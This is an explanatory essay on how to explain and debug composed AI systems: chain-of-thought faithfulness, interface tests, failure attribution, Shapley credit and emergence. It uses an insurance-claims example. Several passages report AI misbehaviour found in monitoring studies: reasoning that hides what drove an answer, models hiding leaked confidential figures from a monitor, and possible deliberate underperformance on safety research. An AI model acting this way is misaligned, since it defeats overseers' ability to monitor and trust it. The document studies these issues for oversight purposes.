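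The evidence on beliefs is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They changed only one rating in the prompt, by enough to turn 0.50 into about 0.92 or 0.08. The models then chose a different action in roughly a quarter of decisions, but they did so about as often when rerun with no change. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 28% with or without a change to the aggressiveness rating. Wang and colleagues counter that the shifts went in the expected direction nearly 90% of the time. Yet for Qwen3-32B, increasing the aggressiveness rating led to 4.2 percentage points more raises, and decreasing it led to 3.8 points more. If the rating had steered the betting, opposite changes should not have had nearly the same effect.

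Evidence on chains of thought is also mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which they kept writing long after settling on an answer. It also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends treating the written reasoning as weak evidence if altering it rarely changes the answer.

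*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which studies school mathematics problems, warns that if right answers often come with invalid steps, an observer can't simply infer from the steps how the model reached its answers. A wrong answer can also come with an accurate explanation. For example, an assessor could truthfully state that it had subtracted the deductible from $4,150 and still be wrong about the claim.

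In at least one leading model, written reasoning has become less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the results showed why auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought are important. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, while monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better.

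Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter, less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Much of the gap closed when it wrote more. In one set of health questions, though, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its written reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale. Written reasoning is still worth reading, because monitors with access to it did substantially better overall than monitors with access only to actions.

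A model's internals may eventually help to check such reports. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used J-space readings to compare faithful and unfaithful reasoning. The two followed a similar path through the model's layers but differed systematically, depending on how far the reasoning had progressed. No single layer separated them, so this is not yet a simple check. Self-reports also take more compute than they first appear to once checking is included. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, and says this takes significant compute.

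### Behaviour at the interface

The third approach treats the model as a closed box and explains it from a record of inputs and outputs. Preferably, the record includes inputs that the engineer chose to distinguish between possible causes. Zhu and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP, two established methods for estimating which parts of an input mattered, work this way and so apply to any type of model.

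Suppose the insurer tests its reader on 200 printed and 200 handwritten invoices with known amounts. The reader gets 2 of the printed ones and 18 of the handwritten ones wrong. The engineer can now predict errors on about 9% of similar handwritten invoices, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. If most of the 18 errors are swaps of two neighbouring digits, the engineer can also predict the kind of error. A further test could use the same amounts in clearer handwriting to see whether the handwriting or the numbers cause the errors.

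The checker needs a different test. The engineer could send it 50 claims in which the two proposals match but both ignore the deductible, which the checker can see in the policy clauses. If it approves all 50, it is probably comparing the proposals with each other and not with the policy. The engineer can then explain the checker's role in the system without knowing its weights.

Each component needs a set of test cases with known answers and enough repeated runs to account for variation in the model's outputs. The engineer can reuse the cases after an update. With enough testing, the results can support a contract, a statement of what the component guarantees about its outputs when its inputs meet stated assumptions.

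Tests at the interface reveal little about untested inputs, such as invoices in another alphabet. They also can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. OpenAI gives the example of a model that performs badly in safety research, where it is hard to tell from the model's actions alone whether it lacked the ability or underperformed deliberately. Some of Astra's better scores under action-only monitoring need similarly careful interpretation. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them in more conspicuous places.

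### Where an explanation of a model stops

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any explanation of a model's internals can cover only so much. They define a language model as a network that takes a text and returns probabilities for the next piece of text, and a system as software that uses such a model to produce something useful. Even a program that only picks one word after another from those probabilities counts as a system. On this definition, reading a chain of thought is a way to explain a system, because the text exists only after that program has run.

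They start from the fact that people deal with systems, which send money or delete files, while a network only computes probabilities. As they put it, "Though models may think, only systems behave". Explaining an action therefore requires explaining both the network's probabilities and what the surrounding software does with them. The software adds little to the explanation if it simply prints the most likely words. If it runs the model in a loop, combines several models or lets many agents interact, most of the explanation may lie outside the network. They compare interacting agents to a flock of birds or a market, which an analysis of one bird or one trader may not explain.

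Suppose the insurer approves another claim for $1,200, and the policyholder receives $1,200 twice. The bank made the first transfer but took forty seconds to confirm it. The control program calls the payment tool again if it gets no confirmation within thirty seconds, and the tool sends money on every call.

Suppose too that researchers have a complete account of assessor A, down to every feature and circuit. The account explains why A proposed $1,200 but not why there were two transfers, because A ran once and had finished before the first one. If both assessors had proposed $1,100, the system would have sent $1,100 twice, and if people had replaced both assessors and proposed $1,200, it would still have paid twice. A rule that rejects a second transfer for the same claim would have prevented the error without changing any model. The account of A doesn't fully explain the amount either,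 since the system pays the lower of two proposals and the other came from assessor B.

Someone who defends research on model internals could fairly answer that the researchers studied the wrong component. In the burst-pipe claim, the error did begin inside a model, the reader, and an account of its internals might explain the transposed digits. But somebody first has to find out which component to study, and the double payment began in ordinary code and a slow bank. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a causal account of a whole system feasible, and they don't claim that mechanisms are the wrong thing to look for. They regard their field's focus on single models as a historical accident.

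### What to ask of each component

A component's behaviour at its interface is usually the most useful place to start when explaining the larger system. Describing a component by the fields and messages that other components receive lets an engineer follow an error from one part to the next. This also works for parts that have no learned features and don't write out reasons for their outputs. For example, "Sends a transfer on every call, even for a claim already paid" is an interface description of the payment tool. It is also the key fact in explaining the double payment.

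Examining a model's internals is worth the effort when the important inputs are too rare or too dangerous to test, or when the question is whether the model failed deliberately. A model's explanations of its own behavior are better treated as hypotheses to test. If an assessor model writes that it reduced a payout because the damage was minor, the engineer can vary the damage and see whether the proposed payout changes.

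In a composed system, one component's explanation may also be another component's input. The assessors might send the checker their reasons along with their proposals, and persuasive reasons could lead the checker to approve a bad proposal even if they had nothing to do with how the assessor reached it. The engineer can test for this by swapping the reasons between two claims, without changing the proposals, and seeing whether the checker's decisions change.

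## Explaining how components work together

The engineer must know that the checker receives the assessors' reasons before swapping those reasons between claims. A composition-level account supplies such facts. It contains a graph of what each component sends to which others, a record of where each piece of information came from (its provenance), and the points where something determines which component runs next (where control passes). For the burst-pipe claim, all of this fits in a small table.

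| What passes | From and to | Where it came from | What determines the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, 4,150 | Reader to retriever, assessors and checker | Handwritten invoice | Fixed code |
| Clauses, with the $250 deductible | Retriever to assessors and checker | The policy | Fixed code |
| Two proposals of $3,900 | Assessors to checker | Amount field minus the deductible | Fixed code |
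| Approval | Checker to control program | Fields, clauses and proposals | The checker's output: pay, or return the claim |
| Transfer of $3,900 | Payment tool to bank | Lower of the two proposals | Whether the bank confirms within thirty seconds |

The third column shows that both proposals trace back to the same field. The last column matters for failures such as the double payment, where the amounts were right but control returned to the payment tool.

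### Rebuilding the account from a trace

When agents choose their own tools or partners, an investigator has to rebuild the graph from the trace. Many agent frameworks write their traces in a standard format called OpenTelemetry, which divides a run into spans. A span records one operation, such as a call to a model, with its start time, input, output, and an identifier for the operation that started it. The investigator can use these identifiers to nest the spans and follow the flow of control.

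Tracing the flow of information takes more inference, because the investigator has to match outputs with later inputs. If the reader produces 4,150 and an assessor's prompt contains 4,150 a second later, the number almost certainly came from the reader. The match is less certain if the agents paraphrase each other or the same figure appears in several places. The investigator doesn't have to guess if the system attaches an identifier to each value when it first appears and keeps it attached.

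Even a partial reconstruction of how a system reached its answer can change the diagnosis of an error. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined a run of ChatEval, a system in which several agents discuss an answer, on school mathematics problems. They could compare the first agent's answer with the final one for 371 problems. The system turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into right ones. In one example, the right answer was still in the agents' responses but missing from the final output. From the final score alone, a reader might conclude that the model can't solve the problem, but the trace gives a reason to examine how the system combines its answers. Fu and colleagues add that these comparisons don't establish which mechanism caused the losses.

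Traces also leave out a lot. A span contains everything in an assessor's prompt but doesn't show which parts affected the proposal. If $250 appears both in the policy clauses and in an old claim stored as an example, the assessor could have taken the figure from either. Zhu and colleagues note that investigators often can't see which memories an agent retrieved or ignored. They also describe systems that serve many users at once, where a failure might come from a bad decision or from two requests competing for the same resource, and where the logs of the two requests overlap.

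A trace also doesn't record what didn't happen. The burst-pipe trace doesn't show the loop from the checker back to the assessors, because the checker approved the claim the first time. It also has no entry recording that the checker lacked the invoice. An investigator would notice that only by comparing the graph with what a checker should receive.

Finally, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, with the consequences of an early decision appearing many steps later. An ordinary program, by contrast, usually stops with an error message where it fails.

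### The decisive error

Failure attribution means identifying which component, at which step, caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t of a failed run. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

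Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

so that correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes pass this test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

In the burst-pipe claim, the earliest mistake whose correction would have produced the right payout is the reader's 4,150. Sending $1,200 at the last step would also have produced it. Correcting the final action of a run often fixes the outcome, which is one reason to prefer the earliest step. But this preference is a convention, and the earliest mistake may be the hardest to prevent.

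Some failures also have no decisive error under this definition. Suppose the reader writes 4,150 and the retriever also finds the wrong clause, with a $100 deductible, so the system pays $4,050. Correcting only the amount gives $1,350, and correcting only the clause gives $3,900. The right payment is $1,200, so neither mistake counts as decisive, although together they account for the whole error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because its causes can interact.

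Another difficulty is what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any early mistake decisive, because someone repairs the later steps too. *ReCast* (2026) has the system itself rerun from the corrected step, which is a stricter test and one that an engineer can carry out. It also warns that steps other than the one targeted may still contain errors.

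### Attribution by reading

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm had assembled most of the systems, each for one question, but one of them, Magentic-One, was a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts read the logs and identified the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. They did not rerun the systems, so each label is a judgement about what a rerun would have shown.

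Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o try to find the same agents and steps. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The averages below cover both kinds of system and include tests with and without giving GPT-4o the correct final answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
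|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o was therefore somewhat useful for finding the responsible agent but almost useless for finding the decisive step. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. But the methods' mistakes partly averaged out across all of Magentic-One's failures, and each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, so a developer would know where to start.

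*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a different task: to find, locate and categorize every error in a trace. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents answering research questions and fixing software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the category and location of 18% of errors on the research questions and 5% on the software tasks. The length of the traces was part of the problem. The research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens (pieces of words), with the longest at 7.5 million, and three of the eight models could not process the software traces.

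Even a complete list of errors doesn't explain a failure. About 42% of the errors in TRAIL were badly formatted outputs or departures from instructions, and many had little impact. For example, an assessor that forgets to bold a heading has made an error, but the error doesn't change anyone's payout.

Models have improved a great deal since these two studies, but better models can't remove the uncertainty in the labels. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators independently looked for the earliest point at which a failed run could be repaired. All three chose the same point 74% of the time, and at least two agreed 96% of the time. This agreement is decent, but where the annotators disagreed, a model that chose a different point from the label might have found an equally good repair.

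A method can also score well by always naming the last step as the decisive one. Canale and Soulis (2026) report in *ReplayRCA* that Naagarajan and Streif found this guess correct 67% to 96% of the time on the test suites they examined. It did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a rerun could confirm.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis of an agent's failure by testing whether the proposed fix works. Their agents run the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. After a failure, a second model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the exact state before that step and checks that every earlier observation comes back unchanged. It then carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue.

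The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the study also replays the original action from the same point as a placebo. With five continuations of each kind, the score is

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

Even replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 28% of the time.

In one failed run, an agent calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries but sent an incorrect or incomplete email. Nine of the thirteen diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43. Seven of these replacements succeeded in all five continuations, while the placebo succeeded in one of five, so each of those seven models scored 80 points. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which succeeded in three of five continuations, while the placebo succeeded in none. A benchmark that labeled step 43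 as the error would have marked both of these models wrong. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and had no successes, while the placebo had three. The placebo's success rate fell from three in five at step 42 to one in five at step 43, so five continuations are too few to support fine distinctions in a single case.

On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Kimi K3 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 48, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43. None of the differences between models were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired. These results are among the best of 2026, but comparing them with GPT-4o's 14% doesn't show how much models have improved, because that figure measured agreement with experts and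 these measure successful repairs.

When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its score fell from 45 to 28, so picking the last step, the shortcut that beats the labels, does not carry over to repairs. The model scored 31 when it had to watch the runs live and intervene before knowing they would fail. It often intervened too early, and the agent later repeated its mistake.

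A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the cause of an error because, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, the best place to intervene may be later than the original mistake. An insurer can use the repair to recover from errors, but to prevent them it may still need to look for the cause in earlier steps.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) intervenes by having the agent choose its action at one step again, under the same conditions, and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. This shows whether an unlucky choice mattered, but it can miss consistent mistakes. If the insurer's reader misreads a certain person's handwriting every time, running it again gives 4,150 again and the outcome doesn't change, even though correcting the field would fix the payout. To find such mistakes, an engineer has to supply the correct action.

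Replay is much harder outside a simulation. An engineer can't undo a bank transfer to try again, websites change, and agents may depend on random choices or on state that nobody recorded. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a separate question whether a reconstructed situation is close enough to the original to be worth analysing. Long reruns are also hard to interpret. According to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test, so its method edits the information available at a single decision point instead of rerunning the whole task. The insurer could avoid making real payments during replay by using a copy of the payment tool that records transfers without sending money.

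### Types of failure that recur

Replay explains one run at a time, but a developer with hundreds of failed runs also needs to know which types of failure recur. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these types in MAST. Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, without a preset list of failures, and identified 14 types. Three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

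| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

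These shares are approximate. When Cemri and colleagues compared o1 with human experts, it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of its labels were right. The traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may well repeat themselves less.

Classifying a failure with MAST can suggest a different fix from looking for its decisive error. In the burst-pipe claim, the decisive error suggests improving the reader, while under MAST the checker's review would count as incomplete verification, which suggests giving the checker the invoice. MAST deliberately focuses on failures that a better design could reduce, so its 44% figure for system design can't show that design matters more than model quality.

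Better evidence comes from two changes to ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have job titles. In some runs, a subordinate agent had ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say improved task success by 9.4%. Adding a check that the program met the task's goals improved it by 15.6%. Both tests used the same model, so the gains came from how the agents and checks were arranged. Cemri and colleagues say that many tasks still failed.

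Classifying a failure also doesn't identify its cause. Cemri and colleagues note that when an agent acts without some information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have dropped it from the context. If an engineer puts the information back into the agent's prompt, the result should differ depending on which of these happened. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that it may be feasible to predict which types of failure a system will show from its design. One of its three case studies, in which the agents settled on a compromise, didn't fit neatly under any single type.

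### Dividing the credit

A developer may also want to know how much each component contributes to the system's accuracy over many runs. Suppose a simpler version of the claims system has one assessor. Without the assessor, the control program proposes the claimed amount minus a standard deductible. Without the checker, it pays the proposed sum. If the checker returns a claim and there is no assessor to revise it, the program pays the sum it first proposed. The insurer measures accuracy with both components, with each one alone, and with neither. A second, invented system serves as a comparison.

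| Components present | Claims system | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Assessor only | 70% | 80% |
| Checker only | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

In the claims system, the two components together add 40 points. Taking the assessor out of the full system costs 40 points and taking the checker out costs 20, which makes 60, so these losses can't be shares of the total. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. Add the components one at a time in every possible order, record how much each adds when it arrives, and take the average:

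φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v is the accuracy and S is the set of components already present when i is added. Two components can be added in two orders. If the assessor comes first, it adds 20 points (from 50 to 70) and the checker then adds 20 (from 70 to 90). If the checker comes first, it adds nothing and the assessor then adds 40. The assessor's Shapley value is therefore (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points, and the checker's is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10 points.

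Shapley values always add up to the total gain. They give equal credit to components that contribute equally in every combination, and none to a component that never changes the result. If two measures are added together, each component's value for the combined measure is the sum of its values for the two. Shapley values are the only division that meets all four conditions.

The checker's 10 points are easy to misread, however, because the checker doesn't add exactly 10 points in any configuration. It adds nothing alone and 20 points alongside the assessor. The assessor alone adds 20 points, and the other 20 appear only when the checker returns bad proposals to an assessor that can revise them. The Shapley calculation splits those 20 points equally between the two components.

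In the comparison system, the assessor adds 30 points with or without the checker, and the checker adds 10 with or without the assessor. The Shapley values are again 30 and 10, although the components don't depend on each other. Removing the checker would lower accuracy by 20 points in the claims system but by 10 in the comparison system. An explanation of how components work together should therefore give the accuracy of each configuration along with the Shapley values.

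The values are also imprecise. If the insurer tested each configuration on a separate random sample of 200 claims, the checker's true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points.

### When a component cannot be removed

Zhu and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't suit pipelines. Calculating them requires a result for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n components, but most subsets either can't run or are certain to fail. For example, a planner can't plan without the perception module's output. They add that the components of a pipeline multiply one another's performance, whereas Shapley values work best when components are comparable alternatives.

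The full claims system, which has six parts and so 64 subsets, confirms this. A payout requires the reader, the retriever, the payment tool and at least one assessor, while the checker is optional. Only 6 of the 64 subsets can therefore produce a payout, even if an engineer rewrites the control program to work without the missing parts. The engineer could count the other 58 as having zero accuracy, but the resulting scores would be of little help in finding the source of errors. If a pipeline had 90% accuracy and needed all three of its parts, each part would get credit for 30 points, even if one of them caused every remaining error.

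An engineer can replace a component with a weaker one instead of removing it. The insurer could replace the reader with basic text-recognition software and the assessor with a small model. The system would then run with any subset of its original components, so the calculation could be completed.

To test this reply, suppose the system gets a claim right only if the reader and the assessor both do, and that their chances of being right multiply. The real reader is right 95% of the time and the real assessor 90%, so the system's accuracy is 85.5%. The engineer can choose between two pairs of stand-ins.

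| | Poor reader (60%) and fair assessor (80%) as stand-ins | Fair reader (90%) and poor assessor (50%) as stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand-ins | 48% | 45% |
| Real reader, stand-in assessor | 76% | 47.5% |
| Stand-in reader, real assessor | 54% | 81% |
| Both real | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Reader's Shapley value | 29.75 points | 3.5 points |
| Assessor's Shapley value | 7.75 points | 37 points |

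The system is the same in both columns, yet most of the credit moves from the reader to the assessor. So using stand-ins lets the subsets run, but the values then measure how much better the real components are than those particular stand-ins. That is useful if the stand-ins are real options, such as last year's reader or a cheaper model the insurer might rent. If the engineer picked them only to make the calculation possible, the values are close to arbitrary.

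A stand-in can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to its quality. If the small assessor writes "about $1,200" and the control program accepts only digits, every claim fails because of the format mismatch, however good the estimates are. The stand-in therefore has to accept the same inputs and return the same output format as the component it replaces. The number of tests is a further limit, since twenty components have over a million subsets, but engineers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

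When agents are too closely linked to swap individually, researchers can change the whole arrangement while keeping the model and tools the same. Fu and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks. A single agent got 76.7% of the answers right, while six multi-agent arrangements ranged from 67.9% to 79.7%. ChatEval, one of the six, scored 85% on following instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent, but only 4% on competition mathematics, compared with 49%. Since the model was the same, these gaps come from the arrangement. Researchers would still have to change ChatEval's connections one at a time to find out which is responsible.

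## Behaviour of the whole that no single component shows

Researchers often call an effect emergent when rearranging a system's parts changes what the system can do, as it did with ChatEval. In the broadest sense, emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that none of its components shows alone. This definition covers almost everything a composed system does. In the claims system, for example, no single part handles a claim from start to finish. It is therefore more useful to ask how a behaviour follows from the parts and their connections than whether it is emergent.

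### Weak and strong emergence

Sometimes a property that no single part has is easy to work out from facts about the parts. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau gives the example of a circle. None of its points has a shape, but anyone who knows that they are all the same distance from a centre can work out that they form a circle. Bedau calls such a property resultant.

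A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their interactions, but people can derive it only by running the system or simulating it step by step. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, illustrates this with the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Anyone can check that a square of four living cells never changes, but a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino expands irregularly and scatters debris across the grid. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to let the game run.

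The definition also covers systems that involve chance, because Bedau counts each random event as an input from outside. A language model's randomly sampled words would be such inputs, so someone who had recorded them and everything else that entered the system could in principle derive the rest of the run.

A strongly emergent property has effects that the parts and their interactions don't account for, so even a perfect simulation of the parts would not reproduce it. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Bedau accepts that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and thinks it plays no role in current science. Composed AI systems give no reason to invoke it either, since ordinary computers carry out every step.

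Bedau says that the need to simulate weakly emergent behaviour doesn't come from human limitations, because even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes an objection by Wilson and others that the concept concerns only what people can know. The objection has some force for systems built from language models. Hardly anyone can prove that no shortcut exists, so calling such a system's behaviour weakly emergent usually means that nobody has found one.

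### Payouts that double without a broken rule

Suppose the insurer starts accepting claims before repairs, so there is no invoice and the assessors have to estimate the cost. They look up the last approved payout for similar damage and may propose up to 5% more or less. Each assessor proposes 2% more. The checker confirms that the proposals match and are within the 5% limit, the system pays, and the new payout becomes the reference for the next claim.

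| Round | Last approved payout | New payout | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,224 | 2% |
| 10 | $1,434 | $1,463 | 2% |
| 20 | $1,748 | $1,783 | 2% |
| 35 | $2,353 | $2,400 | 2% |

After 35 rounds, the payout for the same damage has doubled. An engineer who tested the assessors or the checker against the rule would find no violation, and an auditor who opened any one case file would find a small, permitted increase. The system still looks nearly decomposable within a single claim, but the store of past approvals now connects each claim to the next.

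Anyone who knows about that connection can calculate the result:

payout after n rounds = $1,200 × 1.02ⁿ

Because 1.02³⁵ is almost exactly 2, anyone can predict the doubling without running the system. The doubling is therefore resultant in Bedau's terms, even if it surprises the insurer.

A careful tester might have noticed that each assessor leans 2% upwards. But a system can also drift when its assessors have no such lean. Suppose each assessor independently proposes either 2% more or 2% less than the last approval, with equal chances, and the checker accepts the difference. The system pays the lower proposal, so the payout rises only when both assessors go up, which happens a quarter of the time. On average it changes by

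0.25 × 2% − 0.75 × 2% = −1% per round

and after 35 rounds the average payout has fallen by about 30%, to $844. Two unbiased assessors have produced a system that underpays more and more.

In a weakly emergent version, the assessors could search for several similar claims and weigh them up in writing. Each approval would change what later searches find, so the payouts would depend on which claims arrived and in what order. The insurer would probably have to run the system on realistic sequences of claims to learn how payouts would change over time.

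### Can explanations of the parts account for a failure?

Zhu and colleagues argue that they can't. Their argument has three premises:

1. Explanations of different components come in forms that nobody can directly compare or combine. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered, attention weights mark words, and an execution log lists actions.
2. Errors spread over time. A misreading at one step may constrain the reasoning two steps later, influence the choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. Explaining why the system took each action doesn't explain why the whole run failed.
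3. Real systems handle many requests at once, so a failure may leave thousands of component explanations from overlapping runs, with no way to tell which request failed.

They conclude that agentic systems have emergent failure modes, which explanations of the individual components don't capture even when combined. They support this with reasoning and hypothetical cases, not an experiment.

The conclusion is correct if the "sum" is a set of separate explanations that leaves out how the components connect. Perfect explanations of the two assessors and the checker wouldn't show that payouts double, because none of them covers the store of approvals. But an explanation of a composed system would normally include the connections, the inputs and the history, which makes the premises much weaker.

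Although explanations of different components come in incompatible forms, an investigator can restate most findings as claims about what each component sent. A saliency map of an invoice cannot be compared directly with a log of a bank transfer, but "the reader wrote 4,150" and "the payment tool sent $3,900" both describe values in the case file. Restating findings this way loses some detail and is harder when agents exchange long passages of prose.

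Errors that spread over time are hard to understand by looking at one step in isolation. With a trace and a replay, an investigator can change an early step and see what follows. This works even with feedback loops, because the causal model can treat the assessor's proposals in rounds 1 and 2 as separate variables, which turns the loop into an ordinary chain, 35 links long in the payout example.

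The main difficulty with overlapping runs is record-keeping. An investigator can separate the runs if every message includes the identifier of its request and the system logs when each component was busy. Without those records, a whole-system explanation of the failure is no easier to establish than a component-level one.

So the argument is about what is practical, and it gives no reason to think that failures can't, in principle, be explained by the components. This reading fits the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, since methods that trace causal chains across many steps and track how errors propagate would help only if failures do arise through the components.

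The practical difficulty is still serious. As Bedau notes, a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to take in, and it can obscure a simpler explanation that applies to systems with different parts. The explanation "each approval raises the reference for the next" would account for the doubling just as well if both assessors were human, and an overseer would learn more from it than from 35 accurate case files.

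### Measuring whether a group acts as one

Some researchers have tried to replace loose talk of emergence with a measurement. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. This is information that several components provide jointly but that none provides alone. For two components, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y, the decomposition is

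I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

where I measures, in bits, how much knowing the components reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Redundant information is available from either component.

In the rising version of the payout example, the proposals always match, so either one alone reveals the payout. All of their information is redundant, so the doubling can't count as emergent under this criterion. In the falling version, the uncertainty about whether the next payout will rise is 0.81 bits. One assessor's choice removes 0.31 bits, and both choices together remove all 0.81. Under the redundancy measure that Riedl and Rosas use in their examples, the remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic. The falling payouts therefore meet the condition, even though their average can be predicted with a line of arithmetic. Synergy shows that an investigator has to look at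 the components together. Bedau's kind of emergence is a stronger finding, because it means that someone has to run the system.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all use the same strategy do poorly because they overshoot and undershoot together. If all ten always guessed the same number, their total could only be a multiple of ten.

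Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. One gave only the rules, another also gave each agent a persona, and the last added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of the tests for synergy was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, adjusted for an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up. A separate measure showed how much the guesses of three agents jointly revealed about the group's next error, which Riedl treats as a sign of coordination. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

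| Instructions | Evidence of synergy | Evidence that three agents' guesses predict the group's error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Strong (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | None (p = 0.97) |
| Rules and personas | Strong (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | None (p = 0.85) |
| Rules, personas and thinking about others | Weaker (p = 0.02) | Strong (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

So groups can have a good deal of synergy with almost no coordination. Even in the coordinated groups, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than the most informative pair. Riedl interprets this as agents aligning with the shared feedback, without more complicated teamwork.

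The results are less useful for judging one particular system. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the synergy test at p < 0.05, which is no more than chance would produce. The strong evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl acknowledges that the experiments cover a single task and that estimating these quantities from short games is difficult.

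### Groups that fail where one agent succeeds

A more direct approach is to compare a group's performance with a single agent's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four Claude agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then vote. The facts all four have favour the worse option, while the facts that favour the better one are divided among them. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models managed 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The models could evidently weigh the evidence, so most of the drop in accuracy came from dividing it among agents who then had to share it and believe one another.

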